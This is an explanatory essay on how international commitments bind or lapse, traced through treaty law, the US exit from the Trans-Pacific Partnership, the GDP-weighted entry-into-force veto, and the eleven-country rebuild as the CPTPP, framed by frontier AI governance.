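# The US exit from the Trans-Pacific Partnership and the durability of international commitments on frontier AI

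## What makes an international promise binding on a country?

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement that the United States and eleven other countries around the Pacific signed in February 2016. The United States never ratified it, and in January 2017 a new president, Donald Trump, withdrew by memorandum from the agreement his predecessor's administration had negotiated. Without the United States, the agreement could not take legal effect in the form the twelve had signed. Later governments may likewise drop the promises that governments now make to each other about artificial intelligence.

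Many of those promises concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier this year may be ordinary the next. Governments want commitments from one another about such models partly because a dangerous one can do harm far from the country where a company built it, for instance by helping someone attack computer networks or make a weapon. They also worry that restraining their own companies may only let foreign ones overtake them, so each has a reason not to impose limits unless others do too.

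How easily a later government can drop a promise depends a good deal on politics. It also depends on the kind of promise and on how far it had moved through a fixed series of legal steps.

### From negotiation to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty in force since 1980, contains most of the rules on making and leaving treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or a "partnership" can be a treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention, but customary international law binds even states that have not signed a treaty. American courts and the executive branch generally treat the convention as a statement of customary law on many matters, according to Stephen Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a Congressional Research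 Service report.

Negotiation ends when the states adopt a text. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose another rule by the same majority. Adoption settles the wording but does not oblige any state to carry it out.

The next step is signature. Treaties among many countries usually let states sign "subject to ratification", which the United Nations *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls simple signature. A state that signs this way signals that it intends to move toward ratification, but it takes on no positive obligations under the treaty. Some treaties bind on signature alone, but most of these are agreements between two countries.

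The government then seeks domestic approval, which may mean a vote in parliament, new legislation or both. In international law, ratification is a later and separate act, although people often use the word for the parliamentary vote. To ratify, the government gives a signed document consenting to the treaty's obligations to the depositary, the state or body that keeps the treaty and records what each country does with it. The UN Secretary-General is depositary for more than 550 treaties; when states negotiate outside any international organisation, the host of the conference customarily takes the role. Even after a parliament approves a treaty, the country remains outside it until the government deposits the document. In the United States, the president ratifies a treaty after the Senate consents.

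A country that signs a treaty generally has no deadline for ratifying it. The United States signed the Genocide Convention in 1948 and ratified it in 1988, an example that the law professor Curtis Bradley (2002) gives in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty*.

A treaty binds the countries that have ratified it only after it enters into force, which usually requires enough ratifications to meet a threshold that the negotiators write into the text. If they set no threshold, every negotiating state must consent. Some thresholds are a simple count of countries. Others name particular countries or give more weight to large ones, which can make a single state a pivotal party, meaning that the threshold cannot be met without it. States can agree to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait, but unless they have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop applying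 it by announcing that it will not join.

Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith and may not use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A party may leave only by following the treaty's exit clause or getting the consent of all the other parties. If the treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal without that consent only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires at least twelve months' notice.

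### The duty that comes with a signature

A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it is not bound by the treaty's terms, but Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". This duty lasts until the state has "made its intention clear not to become a party to the treaty". A similar duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty and is waiting for it to enter into force, provided the wait is not unduly long.

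If two countries sign a treaty for the return of looted paintings and the one holding the paintings burns them, it has clearly defeated the treaty's object and purpose. Most cases are much harder to judge because the convention doesn't define the phrase. Bradley found it unclear what the duty requires when a treaty sets up a new institution, and how long the duty lasts. A long delay might show that a state doesn't intend to join, though the United States took forty years to join the Genocide Convention.

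President Bill Clinton signed the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court to try individuals for the gravest international crimes, on 31 December 2000, three weeks before leaving office. He said that the treaty had "significant flaws", that signing would let the United States influence how the court developed, and that his successor should not send it to the Senate until the flaws were dealt with. His successor, George W. Bush, did not want to join. On 6 May 2002, in a letter published as *International Criminal Court* (2002), Under Secretary of State John Bolton told the UN Secretary-General that the United States did "not intend to become a party to the treaty" and therefore had "no legal obligations arising from its signature". The letter's only other sentence asked the depositary to record that intention in the treaty's status lists.

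The letter's wording closely follows Article 18. UN News reported in *US says it will not become party to Rome Statute* (2002) that, according to a UN spokesman, the Secretary-General would follow normal practice and circulate the notice to the states concerned. People sometimes call sending such a letter "unsigning" a treaty, which is a little misleading because the letter ended the duty attached to the signature but did not erase the signature itself.

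Bradley judged the letter consistent with international law because signatories have no obligation to ratify. He saw two practical effects. If the United States later refused a request for help from the court, nobody could argue that the refusal defeated the treaty's object and purpose. Member states also could no longer argue that by signing, the United States had given up its objection to the court trying Americans for crimes on a member's territory. The first effect soon became relevant. On 2 August 2002 Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, which restricted government cooperation with the court (Congressional Research Service, 2002). If signing had still obliged the United States not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, other countries could have called that law a breach. It is unclear whether they would have been right, because the test is vague and, as Bradley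 noted, the United States had never expressly accepted Article 18. The letter may therefore have been only a precaution.

The court did not need US participation to go ahead. The Rome Statute received its sixtieth ratification on 11 April 2002, nearly a month before the letter, and that was enough to bring it into force on 1 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Criminal Court*.

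Mali, which had ratified the statute, decided to leave it in 2026, but its withdrawal takes effect only on 24 June 2027 because the statute requires a year's notice (United Nations, 2026). A state that has only signed can be free of its duty as soon as it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Article 18 therefore gives the other signatories little protection. About the most they can count on is that a reluctant government has to reject the treaty openly.

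### Four kinds of American commitment

An American president can make a promise to another country in several ways, which differ in who must agree at home. International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a "treaty", but in American law the word usually means only agreements that go to the Senate. The rest are executive agreements, which make up more than 90 percent of the binding international agreements the United States enters into, according to estimates Mulligan cites. The table draws on his account.

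| Form | Who makes it | What it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (in the American sense) | The president, after two thirds of the Senate consent | The United States, under international law; some provisions also bind US courts directly | In modern practice the president alone, though the law is unsettled |
| Agreement approved by Congress | The president, with a law that both houses pass before or after the negotiation | The same as a treaty | Congress can order an exit; presidents also claim the power to leave unless the law restricts it |
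| Agreement on the president's authority alone | The president | The United States, under international law; in US courts it often yields to a conflicting statute | The president alone |
| Political commitment | The president or officials | Nobody in law; it may carry moral and political weight | The president alone |

Congress approves most trade deals, including the North American Free Trade Agreement of the 1990s. This gives legislators some control over leaving an agreement as well as joining it. When Congress authorised the United States to join the World Health Organization in 1948, it required by law one year's notice before leaving. The Trump administration announced a withdrawal in 2020 and accepted that it would have to wait a year, and President Joe Biden cancelled the notice before it took effect. Congress can also direct a president to end an agreement. In 1986 it overrode Ronald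 Reagan's veto to pass a law requiring the government to end an air services agreement with South Africa, and the administration complied.

Some agreements don't fit neatly into any of the rows. A president may make an executive agreement under the authority of an earlier treaty, such as one on running a military base abroad. International lawyers consider the Paris Agreement on climate change a treaty, but the Obama administration joined it as an executive agreement without going to the Senate. It relied on a mixture of sources of authority, which critics disputed. A later administration gave notice of withdrawal on 27 January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, as the United Nations' notification *United States of America* (2025) shows.

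A treaty can also remain binding under international law when domestic courts no longer apply it. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts apply the later law. Under the Vienna Convention, however, a country cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty, so the US government can follow American law and still breach its obligation to the other countries.

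Political commitments avoid this problem by creating no legal obligation, which is much of their appeal. In a 2025 submission to a UN legal body, the United States praised their "flexibility" and how little procedure they need, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The State Department relied on the president's constitutional authority alone for every such instrument whose legal basis it had published by July 2026, including a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

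Non-binding political commitments are common. Between October 2023 and March 2025, the State Department reported 223 international agreements and 88 significant non-binding instruments to Congress, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. The true number of political commitments is higher because the reporting law exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

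Political commitments can still matter. One example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made promises about borders and human rights during the Cold War. But a US president who inherits a political commitment can drop it without asking Congress or giving legal notice.

### Three failures that people confuse

When a commitment collapses, newspapers tend to report that a country "broke" or "tore up" a treaty. Quite different things may have happened.

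A treaty may never enter into force. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions, in 1996. It was still not in force nearly thirty years later, as Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026) note in *Nuclear Testing*. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific states ratify it, so any one of them can block it. The Arms Control Association calls this requirement onerous in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*. The United States and China have signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

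No country has broken the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by staying out of it, and much of the treaty works even though it is not in force. Its monitoring network has more than 300 stations and detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, although on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which obliges signatories not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose, may also restrain countries. The disarmament campaigner Jackie Cabasso told Inter Press Service that this duty applies to the United States, Russia and China as signatories, and that their moratoria on explosive testing have so far been consistent with the treaty's intent.

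A country that gives notice of withdrawal from a treaty already in force remains bound until the notice period ends, on a date everyone knows. On 27 February 2026, for example, the United States gave notice that it was leaving the 1992 UN climate convention, with effect a year later, according to the United Nations' notification *United States of America* (2026). The treaty continues among the remaining parties. Under the Vienna Convention, it does so even if their number falls below that required for the treaty to enter into force, unless its own terms provide otherwise.

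A broken promise is hardest to detect when the government gives no notice of withdrawal and formally remains a party to the treaty. The other parties must first discover the violation. If they can show a material breach, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose, they have remedies under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. They can unanimously agree to suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and the offender or among all parties. A party that the breach especially affects can suspend the treaty in its own dealings with the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of all the other parties, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might, any of them can suspend its own performance. These remedies all weaken the treaty further, and none of them makes the offender comply. Breaking a political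 commitment is not a legal breach, and the other governments can only protest, retaliate or stop keeping their own commitments.

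## How did one memorandum stop the TPP?

The TPP never entered into force, so Donald Trump broke no treaty when he withdrew the United States from it in January 2017. His decision still stopped the agreement for the other eleven countries, because the text they had signed could not take effect without the United States. It is less clear how much his decision changed, because Congress had already had the signed text for almost a year and its leaders had repeatedly refused to hold a vote.

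### Seven years of talks

The TPP grew out of a much smaller agreement. Singapore, New Zealand and Chile conceived a Pacific trade pact in 2003, Brunei joined them in 2005, and the four concluded it in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP)* (2016). President George W. Bush told Congress in September 2008 that he intended to negotiate with these countries, and Barack Obama recommitted the United States to the talks in November 2009. Australia, Peru, Vietnam and Malaysia joined the talks early, Canada and Mexico at the end of 2012, and Japan in July 2013.

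*Memento Mori*, Kobayashi's study of the TPP's membership rules, recounts that the United States first planned to join the four-country pact, which was open to other states on terms its members accepted. The United States later chose to negotiate a separate agreement. The four-country pact was already operating and could presumably have continued if a newcomer had left. But a new agreement needed a new rule for entering into force, and the US economy was so large that almost any rule based on economic size would give the country a veto.

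Trade ministers from the twelve TPP countries reached a deal in Atlanta on 5 October 2015. Its thirty chapters covered labour standards, drug patents, data flows and state-owned companies as well as tariffs. The twelve countries produced about 40 percent of the world's output, but the US International Trade Commission expected the agreement to raise US output by only 0.15 percent and employment by 0.07 percent. Obama's officials argued that the agreement mattered just as much for strategic reasons, because it would let the United States rather than China write the region's trade rules. The twelve countries signed it in Auckland on 4 February 2016, and New Zealand became the depositary.

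### The vote that Congress never held

Like most American trade deals, the TPP needed an implementing law, which a simple majority in each house of Congress could pass. To prepare for that vote, Obama had secured a "fast-track" law. The House of Representatives passed it narrowly on 18 June 2015 and the Senate by 60 votes to 38 on 24 June (Nakamizo 2016, Japan External Trade Organization), and Obama signed it on 29 June.

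Under fast track, Congress sets objectives for trade negotiations and requires the president to notify and consult it. In return, it gives up its right to amend the implementing bill, limits debate, and must act on the bill within 90 legislative days of receiving it. Some TPP countries refused to negotiate certain points until they were satisfied that Congress could not reopen the text, according to Daugirdas and Mortenson (2016), in *Contemporary Practice of the United States*.

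The process ran to schedule at first. Obama gave Congress the required ninety days' notice on 5 November 2015, so he could sign the agreement in early February at the earliest. The law allowed him to send Congress a bill from 14 March 2016. He submitted a list of the necessary changes to US law on 1 April, and the International Trade Commission delivered its economic study on 18 May. The next step was the bill, which Obama never submitted (Congressional Research Service, *The United States Withdraws from the TPP*, 2017).

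Obama had good reason to hold back, because he probably didn't have the votes. Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House, said so on 11 February 2016, a week after the signing. Critics also had conflicting objections. Orrin Hatch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, wanted drug companies to have longer exclusive access to their data on certain medicines. The TPP gave them five to eight years, while US law gave them twelve. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was running for the Democratic nomination for president, attacked the agreement as a way to raise the profits of large corporations. Others complained that it contained no enforceable rule against manipulating currencies. Fast track had helped Obama get the agreement, but it ruled out amendments, so he couldn't win over reluctant legislators by changing the bill, as presidents often can. Any change to the agreement itself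 would have needed the consent of eleven foreign governments.

The election campaign further weakened the TPP's prospects. Trump called it "a terrible deal" on the day ministers concluded it. Two days later Hillary Clinton, who became the Democratic candidate, said that she could not support it on what she knew so far. Doerer (2016), in *Obama administration acknowledges Pacific trade deal is dead*, described this as a reversal of her earlier position. From then on, neither of the people likely to succeed Obama was promising to bring the US into the agreement.

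Obama's remaining hope was a vote in the "lame-duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the arrival of a new Congress and president. But by 1 September 2016 Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader of the Senate, had already said that the Senate would not vote on the agreement that year, though he left open the possibility that a reworked version could pass under the next president (Goodwin, *TPP Updates*, 2016). In October Ryan told a radio programme that the House would not vote either, because several provisions were a problem and the agreement lacked support (The Christian Science Monitor, *McConnell dashes hopes for Pacific trade deal vote before Trump takes office*). Trump won the election on 8 November. McConnell repeated his refusal the next day, and on 11 November the administration suspended its effort to win a vote and left the agreement's fate to Trump and the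 Republicans in Congress (Lawder, *Obama administration suspends Pacific trade deal vote effort*, 2016).

After the election, fast track could not have forced a vote before the inauguration barely ten weeks later. Its 90-day clock counted only legislative days and started only when the president submitted a bill.

### The memorandum and the letter

On 20 January 2017, the day Trump took office, Japan became the first signatory to notify New Zealand that it had completed its domestic procedures. Its government promised to "tenaciously encourage" the others to follow, according to Scoop's *Completion of Domestic Procedures for the TPP Agreement*.

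Three days later Trump (2017) signed the one-page *Memorandum on Withdrawal of the United States From the Trans-Pacific Partnership Negotiations*, addressed to the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade negotiations. He ordered the Representative to "withdraw the United States as a signatory" and to "permanently withdraw" it from the negotiations. He also told the Representative to pursue deals with individual countries instead, and to notify the other governments and the depositary of the withdrawal in writing. The order to leave the negotiations was a little odd, since they had ended fifteen months earlier.

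The acting Trade Representative sent the letter on 30 January to every signatory and to New Zealand as depositary. The United States wrote that it did not intend to become a party and had "no legal obligations arising from" its signature, according to the depositary's record published by the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. John Bolton used nearly the same wording in 2002 to end the American duty under the Rome Statute. The Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2016) had raised the possibility of such a letter three months earlier, while Obama was still hoping for a vote.

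The TPP's withdrawal clause required six months' notice, but it applied only to a "Party", meaning a state for which the agreement was in force. The agreement was not in force for any state, so the United States could leave at once. No American tariff changed as a result, because the TPP had not yet changed any.

### Who could block the agreement

Article 30.5 of the TPP, reproduced in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, sets out three ways for the agreement to enter into force. Each depends on the original signatories notifying the depositary that they have completed their domestic procedures, which this section calls ratifying for simplicity.

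- If all twelve ratify, the agreement enters into force 60 days after the last notification.
- If two years pass from signature without all twelve ratifying, it enters into force 60 days later, provided that at least six have ratified by then and that those countries account for at least 85 percent of the twelve signatories' combined gross domestic product (GDP) in 2013.
- If that test is not met at the two-year mark, the agreement enters into force 60 days after the signatories do meet it, however long that takes.

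The two years ended on 4 February 2018. A single missing country, however small, could therefore keep the TPP from taking effect until 5 April 2018. After that, only a failure to reach six countries or 85 percent could do so.

The clause also gave signatories a reason to ratify early. Once the agreement was in force for some of them, a latecomer needed the approval of a commission of the existing parties, which normally decided by consensus. Kobayashi pointed out that any early member could therefore keep a latecomer out, or demand a favour for letting it in, even though both had signed the same text. He contrasted this with the trade agreement between Australia, New Zealand and the countries of Southeast Asia, which a late signatory enters automatically 60 days after ratifying.

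A country could block the TPP alone if all the others together fell short of 85 percent. The table makes this comparison with the International Monetary Fund figures that Kobayashi used, in current US dollars as the clause requires.

| Country | GDP in 2013 (billion US dollars) | Share of the twelve (%) | Share of the other eleven (%) | Do the others reach 85%? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| United States | 16,663 | 60.25 | 39.75 | No |
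| Japan | 4,920 | 17.79 | 82.21 | No |
| Canada | 1,839 | 6.65 | 93.35 | Yes |
| Australia | 1,497 | 5.41 | 94.59 | Yes |
| Mexico | 1,262 | 4.56 | 95.44 | Yes |
| Malaysia | 323 | 1.17 | 98.83 | Yes |
| Singapore | 302 | 1.09 | 98.91 | Yes |
| Chile | 277 | 1.00 | 99.00 | Yes |
| Peru | 202 | 0.73 | 99.27 | Yes |
| New Zealand | 185 | 0.67 | 99.33 | Yes |
| Vietnam | 171 | 0.62 | 99.38 | Yes |
| Brunei | 18 | 0.07 | 99.93 | Yes |

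Let *T* be the threshold and *s* one country's share, both as fractions of the total. If every other country ratifies, their combined share is 1 − *s*. The remaining country is pivotal if that is less than *T*, or equivalently if *s* > 1 − *T*. In the TPP, 1 − *T* was 15 percent, so the United States, with about 60 percent, and Japan, with about 18 percent, were both pivotal. Canada, the third-largest economy, was well below 15 percent.

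Under a minimum-number requirement, by contrast, a single country can block the agreement only if every signatory must ratify. With twelve signatories and a minimum of six, any one country could refuse and the other eleven could still meet the requirement.

The same test applies to any treaty with a weighted threshold. To enter into force, the Paris Agreement, for instance, needed at least 55 parties responsible for at least 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. A country could have blocked it alone only if it emitted more than 45 percent of the total, and no country does.

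Countries that could not block the TPP alone could still block it together. Canada, Australia and Mexico held 16.6 percent of the signatories' combined GDP, just enough to do so. The seven smallest economies held only 5.3 percent, but if all seven had stayed out, five countries would have remained, one fewer than the minimum. The three largest economies, the United States, Japan and Canada, held 84.7 percent, so even they needed another country to reach the GDP threshold.

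Tying the test to 2013 also kept countries from gaining or losing a veto as their economies grew or their currencies moved. The Congressional Research Service put the US share at about 65 percent in 2017, which does not match the 2013 data. The difference doesn't affect the result, since both figures are far above 15 percent.

### Why the others accepted an American veto

The negotiators knew what they were agreeing to. On 14 August 2015, seven weeks before the deal, Inside Trade's *TPP Countries Move Toward Japanese Proposal On Entry Into Force* (2015) reported that the twelve countries were close to consensus on a rule proposed by Japan. The agreement would take effect if six countries with 85 percent of the region's economic activity ratified it within two years of the end of negotiations. The article noted that the six would have to include both the United States and Japan. The final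 text counted the two years from signature and allowed countries to meet the test after that period.

Nobody has published the drafting history, according to Kobayashi, so the reasons for accepting this rule must partly be inferred. The most obvious is that access to the American market was a large part of what the other countries stood to gain. The United States already had trade agreements with Australia, Canada, Chile, Mexico, Peru and Singapore, but not with Japan, Malaysia, Vietnam, New Zealand or Brunei. Governments hoped to justify difficult reforms at home by pointing to the huge market they would enter in return. Vietnam, for example, had agreed in a side deal with Washington to amend its labour laws. If the TPP could have started without the United States, these governments might have had to carry out their reforms without gaining that access. The threshold protected them from this,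 but it also gave the United States a veto.

The realistic alternatives also had drawbacks. A rule that all twelve countries must ratify would have given Brunei, with 0.07 percent of the group's GDP, the same power to block the agreement as the United States. Japan's proposal cut the number of permanent vetoes from twelve to two. To remove the American veto as well, negotiators would have needed a GDP threshold of 39.75 percent or lower. An agreement built around the US market could then have taken effect with well under half of the group's GDP.

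At a threshold of 82 percent, Japan would have lost its veto while the United States kept its own. Japan may have wanted the power to stop an agreement that its largest partner could also stop, though no public document shows that it chose 85 percent for this reason. Japan was also worried about delay. Talks in Hawaii had failed in July, and Reuters' *Japan anxious at lull, U.S. 'giving up', in pan-Pacific trade talks* (2015) reported that the economy minister, Akira Amari, had publicly wondered why the Americans had lost their usual "stubborn persistence".

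An American refusal may also have looked less likely in August 2015 than it does in hindsight. Congress had passed fast track only weeks earlier, and Clinton had not yet come out against the deal. The negotiators guarded against the agreement starting without the United States, its largest market, but had no protection if the United States refused to join at all.

Once that happened, the eleven could not just lower the threshold. Article 30.2 lets the "Parties" amend the TPP, but the TPP had no Parties until it entered into force. Kobayashi noted that even if it had been in force, every party would have had to approve an amendment before it took effect. To go ahead without the United States, the eleven had to make a new agreement, which they eventually did.

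### Had the TPP already failed?

In Washington, ratification of the TPP had stalled well before Trump's memorandum. Before the election, when Trump was still widely expected to lose, the leaders of both houses of Congress had ruled out a vote, and the Obama administration gave up ten weeks before the memorandum. Polanco Lazo and Gómez Fiedler wrote in *A Requiem for the Trans-Pacific Partnership* that ratification stalled, most likely for good, after the United States decided to withdraw, which is a fair description of the agreement as a whole.

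Because Congress never voted on the TPP, it is hard to know how strong the opposition was. Public Citizen's *Trans-Pacific Partnership*, a page by a group that campaigned against the deal, claims that the deal's supporters could never have won a majority in Congress. The group had an interest in claiming the victory, but Ryan gave much the same explanation for refusing a vote. Both houses had passed fast track in 2015, so a majority had at least been willing to let Obama negotiate. But a vote for fast track committed legislators to less than a vote for the TPP itself would have, and even then the House margin was narrow. The safest conclusion is that the TPP lacked a majority in 2016 and that nobody who could call a vote expected to find one.

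The TPP could fail without losing a vote. Under Article 30.5, entry into force depended on notifications to the depositary, so a pivotal country could block the agreement as effectively by doing nothing as by rejecting it. Opponents in Congress only had to keep the bill from coming to a vote. After January 2017 even that was unnecessary, because under fast track it was up to the president to submit the bill, and the new president opposed the agreement. Even if Trump had never signed the memorandum, the TPP would almost certainly not have entered into force during his term.

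The withdrawal did close off the possibility that a future president might revive the TPP. The agreement set no final deadline for ratification, and because Obama had signed it while the fast-track law was in force, a later Congress could still have considered it under those rules. Kevin Brady, the Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for trade, seemed to have something like this in mind the day after the election, when he said that the agreement would "remain on hold until President Trump decides the path forward", according to Inside US Trade (2016).

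That possibility may not be entirely gone. Trump wrote "permanently", but one president's memorandum does not bind later presidents. The Congressional Research Service judged that the American notice had ended the ratification process "at least for the time being".

The memorandum and the letter probably had their greatest effect on the other signatories. While Congress was merely reluctant, those governments could hope it would approve the deal later, and in January Japan was still urging everyone to ratify. After the Trump administration had told them for several months that it would not reconsider, all eleven supported going ahead without the United States, and in May 2017 they gave themselves until November to work out how. The open refusal helped them reach that decision more than another year of silence would have.

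New Zealand still lists the original agreement, which only it and Japan ever ratified. According to the ministry's page *Trans-Pacific Partnership Agreement (TPP)*, the agreement cannot enter into force until four more signatories ratify it, including the United States.

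## Can an agreement survive the loss of its largest member?

After Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP, the other eleven countries kept most of its text in a second treaty, the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect less than two years later. By one estimate, the new treaty preserved a little under half of the income they had hoped to gain from the original. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also took effect without the United States. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, still cannot take effect until the United States and several other countries ratify it.

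### How the eleven rebuilt the TPP

At first a rescue looked unlikely. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, said a TPP without the United States would be "meaningless". Australia and New Zealand showed more interest at a meeting in Chile in March 2017, and in April, as hopes of an American return faded, Japan appointed a chief negotiator for an eleven-country deal, as Petri, Plummer and colleagues (2017) recount in *Going It Alone in the Asia-Pacific*. Vietnam hesitated because most of its expected gains came from the American market, while Canada and Mexico were busy renegotiating their trade agreement with the United States. But by November ministers had agreed on the "core elements" of a new treaty, according to the statement in IP-Watch's *TPP Texts Show Suspended IP Provisions* (2017), and the eleven countries signed it in Santiago on 8 March 2018.

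The new treaty has only seven articles and an annex. Article 1, as published in Global Affairs Canada's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*, incorporates the whole TPP by reference, except for the four articles on accession, entry into force, withdrawal and authentic texts. The TPP had no Parties to amend it, but a new treaty can reuse the text of one that never took effect. The eleven could therefore keep the TPP's substance and write new rules for starting, joining and leaving.

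They also avoided reopening the bargains they had made with one another. No country's individual pledges on goods, services, investment or state-owned companies changed, as the Hinrich Foundation (2018) noted. Instead, the eleven suspended 22 provisions, which Schott, in *The TPP*, describes as terms that the United States had insisted on despite widespread opposition. The largest group concerned intellectual property. It included the years of exclusive data protection for biologic medicines that Senator Orrin Hatch had thought too short, patent extensions for patent office delays, and the minimum copyright term. The eleven also narrowed the grounds on which a foreign investor could take a government to arbitration, and dropped some rules on express delivery.

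Governments had accepted these terms largely to secure American participation, so they had little reason to keep them once the United States had left. They suspended the provisions rather than deleting them, which gave them something to offer if it came back. Schott expected that members could revive or revise the provisions as part of a deal to let the United States in. But it would have to negotiate as an applicant, because the CPTPP admits newcomers only on terms agreed with the existing members.

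The eleven remaining countries dropped the GDP test. The CPTPP would enter into force 60 days after six signatories or half of all signatories, whichever was fewer, had completed their domestic procedures. With eleven signatories, both rules required six, so any five countries could stay out without stopping the rest.

If the eleven had kept the 85 percent rule and recalculated it without the United States, Japan and Canada would each have had a veto. On the 2013 figures that Kobayashi used, Japan would have held about 45 percent of the new total and Canada about 17 percent, both above the 15 percent needed to block the agreement. Canada was still asking for special treatment of its cultural industries in November 2017, and with a veto it could have pressed that demand much harder.

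The new treaty also made membership automatic for any signatory that ratified after it took effect, starting 60 days after ratification. The TPP had required existing members to approve such latecomers.

This mattered because several countries were slow to ratify. Mexico, Japan and Singapore ratified in the summer of 2018, Canada and New Zealand followed in October, and Australia then became the sixth (Siripurapu, 2018, *TPP-11 to take effect by year's end after six countries complete ratification*). The CPTPP entered into force on 30 December 2018. Vietnam joined two weeks later, but Peru took until 2021, Malaysia until 2022, and Chile and Brunei until 2023, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership*. Chile needed nearly five years even though it had hosted both the first rescue meeting and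 the signing. If the eleven had required every signatory to ratify, the agreement would have started four and a half years later.

The CPTPP has twelve members again. The United Kingdom signed up in 2023 and in December 2024 began trading under the agreement with the first countries to approve its entry. Canada was the last to approve it, with effect from 1 September 2026 (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *UK secures full access to £13 trillion CPTPP trading bloc*, 2026). In November 2026 the members agreed to open accession talks with Indonesia, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, to finish those with Uruguay soon, and to set up a temporary support office in Japan (Tuoi Tre News, *CPTPP opens accession talks with UAE, Indonesia and Philippines*, 2026). China, Taiwan, Ecuador and Ukraine have also applied, while Costa Rica has halted its entry (La Nación,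 Costa Rica, *Mientras Costa Rica frenó su ingreso, ocho países avanzan para unirse al Acuerdo Transpacífico*).

### How much the eleven saved

Petri and colleagues used a computable general equilibrium model to estimate the value of the agreement with and without the United States. Such a model represents the firms, households and governments of many countries as a set of equations, and calculates the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Their model divided the world into 29 regions and each economy into 19 sectors. They first projected incomes to 2030 with no new trade agreements in the region. They then lowered tariffs and other barriers as each agreement would require, solved the model again, and took the difference in income as the agreement's effect.

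They expected the TPP to raise world income in 2030 by $492 billion with the United States as a member and by $147 billion without it, in 2015 dollars. The table shows their results for each signatory and whether it already had a trade agreement with the United States.

| Country | Existing US trade agreement? | Gain with the US (billion dollars) | Gain without the US (billion dollars) | With the US (% of income) | Without the US (% of income) |
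|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Canada | Yes | 37 | 22 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Mexico | Yes | 22 | 16 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Singapore | Yes | 19 | 13 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Australia | Yes | 15 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Peru | Yes | 11 | 10 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Chile | Yes | 4 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Japan | No | 125 | 46 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Malaysia | No | 52 | 21 | 7.6 | 3.1 |
| Vietnam | No | 41 | 11 | 8.1 | 2.2 |
| New Zealand | No | 6 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
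| Brunei | No | 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| All eleven | | 334 | 157 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| United States | | 131 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The eleven remaining members together kept 47 percent of their expected gains, but the losses were uneven. The six countries that already had trade agreements with the United States kept about 70 percent of theirs. They had less to gain in the American market, and in places like Japan they could now win sales that might have gone to American exporters. The other five kept only about 36 percent. Vietnam, which had expected the largest gain relative to its income, lost nearly three quarters of it.

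The dollar figures deserve some caution because they are forecasts that Petri and colleagues made in October 2017, before ministers had settled which provisions to suspend. They assumed that the eleven remaining members would apply the TPP's original standards in full. They also assumed that 10 percent of certain barrier reductions would spill over to countries outside the agreement, compared with 20 percent if the United States took part. This difference accounts for some of the gap between the two scenarios.

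Other economists disagreed more fundamentally about the TPP's effects. A Tufts University study, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, predicted that the twelve countries would lose 770,000 jobs between them. The model behind the earlier estimates could not have shown lasting job losses, even if the agreement caused them, because it assumes normal levels of employment. The International Trade Commission estimated that the United States would gain less than a third of what that model predicted. The broad pattern, in which the countries most dependent on new access to the American market lost the most, is probably more reliable than any of the totals.

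New members could make up much of the loss. Petri and colleagues also modelled an agreement that added Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines, Taiwan and Thailand. In that scenario the original eleven would gain about $279 billion, more than four fifths of what they had expected with the United States. Indonesia and the Philippines are among the countries now starting accession talks.

### How Russia came to decide Kyoto's fate

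Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 to limit the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries. Like the TPP, it could take effect only if enough countries ratified it and they met a weighted threshold. At least 55 countries had to ratify, and the industrialised ones among them had to account for at least 55 percent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support.

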